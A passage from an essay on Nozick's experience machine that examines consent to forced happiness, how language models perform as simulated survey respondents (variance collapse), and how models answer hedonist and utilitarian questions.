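Severe depression weakens the objection from consent, because the illness can leave people unable to weigh a treatment or to believe that anything could help. Treating it also looks less like creating artificial happiness. In *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, Kahane says that giving antidepressants to severely depressed people is clearly not enhancement, while using them to feel "better than well" is highly controversial. Successful treatment restores a person's ability to decide, whereas living permanently in a machine removes most real decisions. A recovered patient's later approval is also more credible, because the patient can compare both states and knows what the doctors did.

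*EthicsMH* (2025), a pilot set of mental health dilemmas for models, similarly recommends in one case that the clinician should first support the patient's autonomy while keeping the patient safe, and may turn to involuntary care if the risk remains unmanageable. This recommendation is the benchmark's standard for a good answer and doesn't show how models respond.

A patient can also consent in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consented guidance", where people authorise an AI system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets or enforces those goals. A woman with recurring depression might sign an instruction, while she is well, telling doctors to treat her next episode even if she resists. Treating her despite her resistance would then be closer to guidance.

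People in constant pain can often still say what they want. If they can't, a doctor who gives a painkiller is making a safe guess about their wishes, and the dose wears off. Guessing that someone would want to be connected permanently to an experience machine is much riskier. Even when the alternative was prison, a few of De Brigard's students chose to leave the machine. Connecting everyone in terrible circumstances would suit most people like those students but override the wishes of the rest.

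### Separating consent from reality

A grid of cases that vary consent and contact with reality separately can show which loss makes a respondent object to forced happiness. Suppose a clinic can make Elena, a healthy but unhappy accountant, equally content for life by either of two methods.

| | Reality kept | Reality lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | Elena chooses a contentment pill, knowing what it does | Elena chooses a permanent place in an experience machine |
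| **No consent** | The clinic hides the pill in her food | The clinic connects her while she sleeps |

In each case the question is "May the clinic do this?" Respondents with different priorities would answer as follows.

| What matters to the respondent | Chosen pill | Chosen machine | Hidden pill | Forced machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contact with reality only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
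| Both, and each is essential | Yes | No | No | No |
| Elena's happiness only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding all artificial happiness | No | No | No | No |

The chosen machine and the hidden pill are more informative than the forced machine, which almost everyone would reject. The four votes against Opper's compulsory pod are therefore compatible with every row except the one about happiness alone. The polls on free will are closer to the hidden pill but involve a far greater loss. The polls in which eleven models refused to plug in are closer to the chosen machine, but the models judged whether to enter, not whether anyone may provide the service.

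A respondent might think the machine would be bad for Elena but that she is entitled to choose it. If asked only the first question, that respondent would seem indifferent to reality. A second question, "Is this better for Elena?", would show that they think the machine would be bad for her.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to the first question in 90% of replies about the chosen pill, 60% about the chosen machine, 5% about the hidden pill and 2% about the forced machine. Losing reality lowers the "yes" rate by 30 percentage points when Elena consents but by only 3 when she doesn't. The average drop, 16.5 points, would understate how strongly the model's answers favor reality, because without consent there are few "yes" answers to lose. Researchers should report the two rows separately.

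The same grid can include the hard cases. Suppose that making Elena too depressed to decide raised the model's approval of the hidden pill from 5% to 50%, but left its approval of the forced machine at 2%. Her welfare would then outweigh consent in the model's judgments, but not contact with reality. Repeating the test with a month in the machine instead of a lifetime would show how much irreversibility matters. To test the effect of Elena's later approval, researchers could add that she is glad a year afterwards. She would have to say so while off the pill or outside the machine, and knowing what the clinic did.

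## Models as simulated survey respondents

Researchers can simulate a survey by having a language model answer in hundreds of roles, which produces what they call a silicon sample. If silicon samples were accurate, a philosopher could learn in an afternoon how a thousand nurses would judge the experience machine. So far, models predict the majority's choice fairly well but produce too few simulated respondents who choose otherwise. This matters for the classic offer because the people who accept it are a minority, between 13% and 29%.

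### 277 simulated philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026) ran the test closest to the experience machine in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They collected the online profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to the 100 questions of the PhilPapers Survey. The prompt for each philosopher listed an employer, the place and year of the doctorate, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests, followed by a survey question and its possible answers.

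Seven models simulated the philosophers: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama that Shi and Haupt trained further. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Shi and Haupt converted every answer to a number, from 0 for "reject" through 0.5 for "agnostic" to 1 for "accept". They calculated the variance of the answers to each question (the average squared distance from the mean) and averaged it over all the questions.

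The philosophers' average variance was 0.062, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variance, which ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated. Shi and Haupt's project page uses a different selection of answer options and reports a ratio of 1.8 to 3.6. The finding that philosophers' answers vary more therefore seems secure, but the size of the difference depends on how the answers are coded.

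The temperature setting may have caused some of the collapse. Shi and Haupt set it to zero, so a model that only leaned towards refusing for every profile would refuse for all 277 philosophers. They leave higher temperatures to future work. The human and simulated answers also cover different parts of the survey, because the philosophers skipped 81% of the questions and the models gave no usable answer to between 30% and 64% of them.

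The paper's appendix lists the experience machine among eight applied ethics questions but gives no separate result for it. Applied ethics as a whole ranked twelfth of fourteen areas in how accurately the models predicted answers. GPT-5.1's typical error there was 0.39, about one and a half steps on the five-step scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.24.

### False effects of specialism

The models relied far too heavily on the philosophers' specialisms. In the full PhilPapers Survey, the strongest correlation between a professional attribute and an answer is 0.29. Among the 277 philosophers it is 0.57, partly because small samples produce more extreme values by chance. In GPT-5.1's simulation of the same people it is 0.93. That correlation is between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is essentially a living organism.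 Real specialists in the field were 11 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold this view, not a significant difference. In simulations by four of the models, they were 43 points more likely on average. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models rely on associations between words, such as "biology" in the profile and "biological" in the answer.

Some of the strong links between specialty and opinion are real. In the full survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorse theism, 61 points more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this well. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the gap was 69 points in the models' answers. Shi and Haupt list this link among their possible false effects because the gap was only 2 points in their own sample. But that sample has fewer than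 five specialists in ancient philosophy, and the full survey suggests that the models exaggerated a real difference.

Simulated surveys can exaggerate differences between groups and still show low overall variance. A model may assign the same answer to nearly all simulated respondents with the same specialism. It may assign nearly everyone else the opposite answer on some questions and that same answer on many others. A simulated survey about the experience machine could therefore find a wide gap between ethicists and logicians, for example, even if real ethicists and logicians hardly differ.

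### What further training repaired

Shi and Haupt tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to make one of two answers to a question more probable relative to the other. In each of the 3,434 training examples, the preferred answer was a philosopher's real position and the other was its opposite.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance of answers (people: 0.062) | 0.042 | 0.028 |
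| Mismatch with people in how strongly questions correlate (0 is perfect) | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Typical error in applied ethics | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Replies in an invalid format | 6.1% | 10.6% |

After training, the distribution of correlation strengths between questions was much closer to the human one, but the correlations still often linked the wrong pairs of questions. Across all pairs, the trained model's correlations matched the human ones at only 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model also gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions.

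The applied ethics error may have fallen merely because the trained model answered "agnostic" noticeably more often. A model that gave that answer for every philosopher could never be wrong by more than 0.5, even with no information about their individual views.

### What variance collapse would do to the machine figures

On a yes/no question, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. If 29% accept the machine, as in Hindriks and Douven's survey, the variance is 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.21. In a silicon sample where 2% accept, it is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.02. Two people chosen at random from the survey would disagree 41% of the time, compared with 4% for two simulated respondents.

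The formula can also be used in reverse. The table shows the resulting acceptance rate for a hypothetical silicon sample that favours the same side as people but has 1.4 or 2.4 times less variance. Shi and Haupt's ratios are averages over many questions on a five-step scale, so these figures are illustrations rather than predictions.

| Survey | People accepting | Simulated, 1.4 times less variance | Simulated, 2.4 times less variance |
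|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's 1974 offer | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | 29% | 18% | 9% |
| Hindriks and Douven, pill | 53% | 77% | 88% |

Variance collapse pushes the result of each question further towards the side that already has the majority. It makes the machine look less popular than it is and the pill more popular, so the 24-point difference between them grows to 59 or 79 points. A researcher might then conclude that replacing the machine with a pill transforms people's judgment. If the model got the majority wrong on a close question, the pill would instead appear about as unpopular as the machine.

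### Choosing between life stories

The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 28 template stories, each describing a whole life in three to five paragraphs. In one, a folk musician from Tennessee tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied each character's income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and year of death, and added sentences about hardship at work or good health to some stories. Respondents read two stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

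The human respondents were Americans recruited online in March and April 2025. Each made six choices, and most made six more in a second survey. Abdel Haq and colleagues excluded people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They then weighted the sample to match US adults by age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs of stories and an instruction saying it was an adult American. In one version it answered immediately with a letter, and in the other it reasoned first.

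The agreement rates for GPT-5.4 in this table are derived from the correlations in the paper, and the human value is set to 1 in the last three rows.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person's choice | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Response to a difference in income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
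| Response to a difference in length of life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Value of a longer life, measured in income | 1 | 1.44 | 2.26 |

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because people are inconsistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random with probability *ν* and otherwise follows a fixed preference. The correlation between the same person's answers on two occasions is then (1 − *ν*)². The observed correlation was 0.489, so *ν* is about 30%. With that noise removed, an average of 80% of people prefer the more popular story in a pair.

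On this analysis, the model correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92% when it reasoned first, and guessed in the rest. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the true rates could be 100%.

The model was less accurate about how much people value particular things. When it answered immediately, it valued a longer life, relative to income, 44% more than people did, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the gap was 126%, which is too large to be due to chance. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching how people trade income against years of life. When it answered immediately, the model also favoured whichever story came second, about five times as strongly as people favoured whichever came first.

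GPT-5.4 could not have copied these results, because the researchers ran it before they published the human survey. We can't rule out copying for the experience machine, because philosophers have written about Nozick's offer for half a century. The life stories also describe only lives lived in the real world, so they don't test whether a model can predict how people weigh happiness against contact with reality.

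### Predicting the majority and reproducing the minority

Suppose 29% of people accept the experience machine and a model gives "refuse" as every simulated person's answer. The model will be right about 71% of them, while two people picked at random will agree only 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). The model's answer therefore predicts a person's answer better than another random person's answer does, even though the model's answers never vary.

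A silicon sample with the right spread would do worse on this measure. If it accepted in a random 29% of cases, it would match individuals only 59% of the time. Researchers who choose the prompt that best predicts individuals may therefore be choosing one that removes the minority answer.

This is why Shi and Haupt's results and those of Abdel Haq and colleagues can both be true. Abdel Haq and colleagues ask whether a model's choices carry information about what people typically prefer, and they say explicitly that they are not asking whether its answers match the distribution of human answers. Their data suggest that the model's answers don't match it. By their estimates, people would split about 71 to 29 on an average pair of stories, while repeated answers from GPT-5.4 would split about 96 to 4.

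Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more information about each respondent, which could have helped it work out who belonged to the minority. They first added each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk, long life and similar matters. The model changed many of its choices, but overall they came no closer to the respondents' own. With all the information, the correlation between its choices and theirs rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when it answered immediately and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, describes a similar failure in its title.

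Much richer descriptions of respondents may help. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who based simulations of about 1,000 people on in-depth interviews. The simulations matched these people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But researchers who interview that many people could ask them about the experience machine directly.

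### Physicists and philosophers of science

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) also found that simulated answers had accurate averages but too little spread, this time on whether science describes the world as it really is. They used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo answer as each of the 535 people. The prompt gave each physicist's field, experience and type of research, or the position each philosopher had already taken in the debate.

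The simulated average ratings differed from the human ones by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about equally well for physicists. But the simulated ratings varied less, with a standard deviation 14.7 points smaller than among the real physicists and 12.2 points smaller than among the philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or bunched at one end, while the simulated ratings formed a hump. The simulated ratings matched those of individual people only to a limited extent.

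Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also report that the simulated respondents held more coherent views, and "provocatively suggest" that machines may be better philosophers than humans. Their coherence score is higher when a respondent's ratings vary less after the ratings of anti-realist statements are reversed, so someone who rated every statement 50 would get a perfect score. The models' higher coherence may partly be another effect of avoiding extreme answers.

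### Right percentages, wrong people

A silicon sample could have the right variance on every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose 29% of simulated respondents accept the machine and 53% accept the pill, as in Hindriks and Douven's results, but the two answers are independent. About 14% would then accept the machine and refuse the pill (0.29 × 0.47), a combination that is probably much rarer among real people.

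Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a test for this kind of error. They compared people's answers to 100 questions from each of two US surveys with answers from six models simulating people of the same age, sex and other characteristics. For each real person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two sets of answers. They took the distance within which 95% of people had a simulated match and divided it by the distance within which 95% had a match among the other real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the population as well as a second human sample would.

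The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Lower scores were better, and a program that drew each answer independently from the human percentages beat all six, scoring 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. The program had an advantage because it used the human data that the models were meant to match. But even after their percentages were corrected question by question, the models did worse than a statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of questions. More reasoning or larger models such as GPT-5.4 didn't match that method either.

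Kumagae and Kaneko also found that some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced simulated respondents who clustered around typical sets of answers. On the survey about voting and party loyalty, GPT-5.4 nano and others produced simulated respondents who were unusually far from any real one. Raising the temperature might reduce the clustering, but it could also move the simulated respondents further from real ones.

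### When simulated answers count as evidence

Many researchers check that a model matches people on some questions and then trust it on others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this cannot support firm conclusions about people. Even small errors can mislead if they differ between the groups being compared. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which 90% of a model's labels were correct, yet an estimate based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

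Matching human answers on familiar scenarios is also weak evidence that a model will match them on new ones. In a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one tested scenarios that were new to the model. If simulated respondents refused Nozick's experience machine at the same 84% rate as Weijers's students, that would therefore be little evidence that they would match human answers about Elena's hidden pill.

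Hullman and colleagues consider simulation safer for planning studies. A researcher could try fifty wordings of the forced-bliss question on a model, discard those that produce confused answers, and test the most promising few on people. But models often produce effects that people don't show, so the wordings that look most interesting in simulation may not produce the same effects in people.

For firm conclusions, they recommend combining simulated answers with a real sample. In its simplest form, the calculation is

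*estimate = people's average − (model's average for those people − model's average for a larger group)*

Suppose 30% of 200 real respondents accept the machine. The model predicts 5% for those same 200 people and 7% for 10,000 others drawn from the same population. Its predictions are far too low, but they suggest the 200 were slightly less inclined than average to accept. The corrected estimate is 30 − (5 − 7) = 32%. The model's general bias cancels out because it affects both predictions.

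Adding simulated responses to human data has so far improved precision only slightly. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have. Variance collapse, where a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, limits the gain further. If a model refuses the experience machine on behalf of every respondent, its two averages are both zero, and the combined estimate equals the human one however many simulated respondents the researcher adds.

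## Hedonist and utilitarian answers

A simulated survey in which everybody refuses the experience machine leaves out a minority view that some philosophers defend. About 970 philosophers answered a question about well-being in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 123 of them (12.7%) accepted or leaned towards hedonism or a similar view on which only experiences count. More favoured objective-list theories (53.2%) or desire theories (18.6%). The share of hedonists is close to the 13.3% who would enter the machine, but the totals don't show how many people are in both groups. Hedonists can have reasons to stay out, and some people who would enter are not hedonists.

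It is less clear how models would answer the same question. The January 2025 poll, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, covered only the survey's 40 main questions, which do not include the one about theories of well-being. The six models that refused in Opper's debate were judging what would maximise well-being, so they were probably not applying hedonism.

### The case for plugging in

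Hedonists hold that something can make a person's life better or worse only by affecting that person's consciousness. On this view, winning a Nobel Prize benefits the winner only by changing how life feels. If the machine supplies more pleasure than the prize would, the person in the tank has lost nothing that matters. Anyone who disagrees has to say that a life can go badly for someone who enjoys every day of it and never notices anything wrong.

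Most people's preference for reality does not refute this. Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the machine, points out that most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. He also thinks a person with chronic pain or depression can reasonably want to plug in, although Nozick asked readers to set such cases aside.

The main reply is a pair of lives described by Kagan (1994). One businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. Another has the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Hedonists must say that the two lives are equally good, which most people find hard to believe. Hedonists who insist on it need to explain why so many people have the opposite intuition, both here and in the case of the machine.

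### Explaining the refusal away

Silverstein (2000) argues that even the refusal to enter the machine comes from the pursuit of pleasure, because pleasure shapes how people form all their desires. Suppose a woman has always found that true friends please her more than false ones, and so has come to want true friendship for its own sake. On Silverstein's view, her refusal reflects how she acquired that desire and does not show that anything besides pleasure is good for her.

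Buscicchi replies that this argument depends on psychological hedonism, the claim that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure. The machine looks like a counterexample, since most people knowingly choose the less pleasant option. Silverstein would have to appeal to unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. A more modest claim, that pleasure helped to shape this desire, would avoid this objection but would need its own evidence.

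Bramble gives two explanations, and both suggest that hedonists needn't plug in. First, he doubts that a machine could deliver the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was too primitive to imitate human language, faces and gestures convincingly. That was a fair description in 2016, but Nozick stipulates that the machine simulates those pleasures perfectly, so Bramble is changing the thought experiment.

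Bramble's other explanation is that the machine might kill its user. To make the experiences feel real, it has to remove the user's memory of plugging in, and the resulting consciousness might belong to somebody else. Buscicchi replies that Nozick implicitly stipulates that the user survives. This reply works less well against Belshaw's (2014) related argument that Nozick's assumptions conflict with each other, because stipulating both cannot remove a conflict. An ordinary person who suddenly seemed to be a brilliant novelist would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter their memories and self-image drastically. The argument applies only to extravagant programmes, though, because a user who chose a slightly happier version of ordinary life would need much less alteration.

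De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) discuss the version in which two lives feel identical, but one is real and the other is spent in a machine. They suggest that people prefer the real life because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better. People then mistake that moral judgment, on this account, for a judgment about which life is better for the person living it.

The businessman example makes this explanation less convincing. He could run the same company and support the same family in both lives, and so contribute just as much to the world, yet the deceived life still seems worse. Rowland also told his respondents to consider only what was best for Boris, and most of those who chose reality wrote that it matters in itself. Moral judgment may still have influenced them, because people find it hard to ignore morality even when told to. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer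 would need to show that it explains the choices of most of the 90% who chose the real life.

### Why a hedonistic utilitarian may stay out

A hedonistic utilitarian tries to maximise everyone's happiness, so she may refuse the machine even if it would be best for her. Suppose entering adds 100 units of happiness to anyone's life. She would add 100 by entering now, but 200 by first persuading two other people to enter, and she might still be able to enter later. Buscicchi concludes that entering would be right for her only if every other sentient being were already in a machine and she had no obligations to future generations.

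Nozick tried to exclude this reason by saying that others can plug in too. But some people may choose not to, and animals cannot make that choice.

A better reply is that this refusal doesn't defend hedonism about well-being, because the utilitarian who stays out to help others still believes that the machine would be better for her. She also seems committed to welcoming a future in which everyone is inside. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about such a future, in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% said it was a good future that we should want to achieve.

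That result is also hard to interpret. Participants may have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, contrary to the description. Inglis included everyone to remove moral reasons for refusing, but asking about the future of all sentient life may have made participants think more about morality. Her machine also offers much less than Nozick's, whose users have the experience of making friends and writing novels.

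### Pushing the man and refusing the machine

In the January 2025 poll, GPT-4o said that it would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, because minimising harm matters more than avoiding causing harm directly. It still refused to enter the experience machine. These answers are compatible, because a principle about minimising harm does not specify what harms or benefits a person. The table shows how four views would normally apply to the two cases.

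| View | Push the man? | Is the machine better for its user? | Enter while others need help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utilitarianism with an objective list | Yes | Usually no | No |
| Hedonism about well-being, with a ban on killing | No | Yes | Depends on duties to others |
| Hedonistic egoism | Only if it benefits the pusher | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4o's two answers fit both of the first two rows. Those rows differ on whether the machine would be better for its user, which the poll didn't ask. GPT-4o said the machine would deprive it of genuine experiences and personal growth, which fits the objective list better. But the ethical theories the models chose did not reliably indicate their verdicts. When the poll asked for a theory, GPT-4o chose virtue ethics, while Grok-2 chose consequentialism and then declined to push.

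Philosophers also give utilitarian answers more often than hedonist ones. In the PhilPapers Survey, 30.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 22% would push the man off the footbridge, but only 13.3% would enter the experience machine. Even if every hedonist in the survey were a consequentialist, most consequentialists would hold some other theory of well-being.

GPT-4o's answers in favour of pushing may also have been a fluke, because it never favoured pushing in Himmelreich's tests. GPT-4o-mini advised pushing in at most 7% of its replies to three of his four footbridge prompts, but it called pushing "morally permissible" in 92% of its replies to the fourth. A researcher could therefore get almost opposite results from the same model depending on whether the prompt asks if someone should push or if pushing is permissible.

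Even a stable willingness to push would not prove that a model is utilitarian. Himmelreich cites findings that people who endorse such sacrifices sometimes hold egocentric or antisocial attitudes, which are the opposite of a utilitarian's equal concern for everyone.

### Scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separates those two attitudes. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, even when that requires great personal sacrifice. One of these is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. A consistent utilitarian should agree with both sets, while someone who is merely ruthless may agree only with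 the second.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) used the scale to test a model called Delphi, turning each statement into two opposed actions, such as sacrificing the leg and refusing to, and having Delphi judge both. Marraffini and colleagues also used the scale, averaging each model's ratings over six versions of the instructions, some with the numbering reversed. The table shows some of their scores.

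| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 282 people, mostly college-educated | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. The finding on instrumental harm is clearer. Eleven of the 14 models with consistent answers scored above the human sample on beneficence, but many of these were small models. GPT-4 almost exactly matched the human sample, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored significantly below it. An expanded set of 90 statements gave similar results in the nine models that answered it.

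Newer models show broadly the same pattern. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the scale and six other questionnaires to nine models in April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered every item five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most scored high on impartial beneficence, especially GPT-5.4, and low on instrumental harm. The models tended to agree with instrumental harm less in Chinese than in English. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash also had clearly different instrumental harm scores, so a score for one model may not apply to another from the same developer.

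The instructions may have lowered the harm scores. Shao and colleagues told the models to answer policy-sensitive items "under normal safety constraints" and to say how accurately each statement described them, which is an awkward way to ask whether innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage. They compared models with people only on a personality test, so their results don't show whether current models are more or less utilitarian than people.

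Models can also rate harm as more acceptable after discussing it with one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or groups of three for six rounds. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death, all six rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm did not change significantly.

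Human groups shift in the same direction, which Keshmirian and colleagues attribute to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models, by contrast, seemed to become either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial. The models in Opper's study also read one another's arguments, and they still refused to impose happiness by force. If discussion affected them in the same way, it would have made those refusals less likely. But Opper's study used groups that mixed models from different developers, and its scenarios did not involve killing one person to save several.

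Neither part of the scale measures hedonism. A model's strong agreement with all nine statements would be consistent with the view that knowledge and friendship make a life better, and that combination gives no particular reason to recommend the machine.

### Suffering and happiness

There is little good evidence on whether models weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. Raisonne's *Do LLMs prefer negative utilitarianism?* reports an experiment in which four models chose between reducing suffering and increasing happiness by a supposedly equal amount. In 400 trials per model, they chose to reduce suffering between 71% and 88% of the time. But the page lists no author, date or model names, so the figures justify little more than running a proper experiment.

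Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the models follow negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. Raisonne suggests that the models may instead favour people who are worse off, who are usually the ones suffering. The experiment also had no human participants, and people might have made the same choices.

A strong aversion to suffering would make refusals to enter the machine harder to explain. Suppose a person's ordinary life contains 60 units of pleasure and 20 of suffering, and life in the machine would contain 100 units of pleasure and no suffering. If pleasure and suffering count equally, the machine raises the balance from 40 to 100. If suffering counts three times as much, the machine raises it from 0 to 100. A hedonist who gives extra weight to suffering therefore has more reason to plug in. If a model's answers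 give suffering this extra weight but still reject the machine, they must reflect either a value other than how life feels or doubt that the machine would remove the suffering.

### A model trained on Lucretius

Kelly Truelove trained a language model on the writings of Lucretius, a Roman follower of the Greek hedonist Epicurus. Truelove asked it to explain the experience machine and say briefly which position Epicurus would have favoured. Its answer, given in full in Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*, was that Epicurus would probably refuse the machine, even though he considered pleasure the highest good.

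Its main reason was that the machine offers "only the illusion of pleasure" instead of real tranquillity and freedom from pain. This confuses the simulated events with the pleasure, which the user really feels. The model also wrote that artificial experiences would disturb a person's peace of mind and might lead to dissatisfaction. That contradicts Nozick's scenario, in which the user believes that everything is real. The same mistake is plainer in a verse version of the answer, where the user's mind "knows well" what it is missing.

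A better Epicurean argument for refusing is that, if tranquillity is the greatest pleasure a life can contain, a person who is already tranquil gains nothing by entering the machine. This argument uses only hedonist premises and is consistent with all of Nozick's stipulations. It also implies that an anxious person might have good reason to plug in, a possibility the model's answer didn't address.

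Philosophers disagreed in the comments about the value of such answers. Will Roberts dismissed the reply as bullshit that resembled an interpretation of Lucretius, while Kenny Easwaran argued that readers can judge an argument on its merits, whatever produced it. Easwaran's standard is more useful here, and the reply does poorly on it. Rob Hughes described asking chatbots how a man with a boat and a goat could cross a river. They answered a similar, famous puzzle instead of his simple question. The Lucretius model may have done something similar when it gave the familiar objection to the machine in Epicurean vocabulary.

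One brief answer from one specialised model cannot show how well current models argue for hedonism. A fairer test would be to ask current models for the best case for entering the machine, then check whether their replies keep to the thought experiment's stipulations and address cases such as Kagan's businessman.

### Views on request and views by default

A model's default view is the one it gives when nobody has assigned it a role or a side. The six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested argued for whichever side they were given, so a persuasive defence of the machine would show that a model can produce the argument but reveal little about its default view. A model that refuses the machine by default may still be able to explain hedonism.

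Instructions override some models' defaults more easily than others'. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of ethically difficult requests in which Claude models followed moral rules most strictly. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that broke a moral rule. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest to steer. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also two of the three models that scored the replies by majority vote, so they helped grade their own replies. The benchmark measured what models would do for users, not their theories of well-being. Grok's consequentialism has not made it favour the experience machine, since Grok-2 and Grok 4.3 both refused it.

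A model that always refuses to enter the experience machine does not necessarily misrepresent the minority who would enter, just as a philosopher who always gives the same answer does not misrepresent colleagues who disagree. A user who asks for the model's own verdict should expect the same one each time. Making the model accept in 13% of conversations, to match the share of philosophers who would enter, would not be fairer, because users who happened to get a "yes" would have no better reason to believe it than users who got a "no".

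The minority does have a complaint when a user asks what people think, or whether Nozick's argument succeeds. A model that says only that it would refuse to enter leaves out the roughly one in eight philosophers who would enter and the surveys in which most respondents preferred the machine. It also misleads users if it presents the argument as settled, as GPT-5.5 did.

Himmelreich, who was concerned that models often gave utilitarian answers, raises another problem with default answers. A default can reach very many people who are inclined to defer to it, without responding to the details of their situations. The obvious detail to vary in questions about the experience machine is how bad the person's real life is. Hedonists think a patient in untreatable pain has much more reason to plug in than a healthy student does, and many people who value reality would agree. A model that rejects the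 machine for both, with the same reasons, leaves out a difference that matters on either view.

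## Where the models' answers come from and whether they guide behaviour

A model could refuse the experience machine because it has memorised what philosophers usually write about it, because its developer trained it to favour autonomy and honesty, or because it has learned from human writing what people generally value. All three may be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Disguised or newly invented scenario | Model before post-training | Models from different developers |
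|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of philosophy texts | Refusals become less reliable without the familiar cues | Already continues a discussion of Nozick's machine with a refusal | Same refusal and same reasons, because the training texts overlap |
| Post-training | Refusals carry over if the scenario raises issues the training covered, such as deception | No steady refusal | Answers differ where the developers' aims differ |
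| General grasp of what people value | Answers change only when people's answers would | Already predicts people's choices, but may not offer them as advice | Similar answers, even to new scenarios |

### Memorised philosophy

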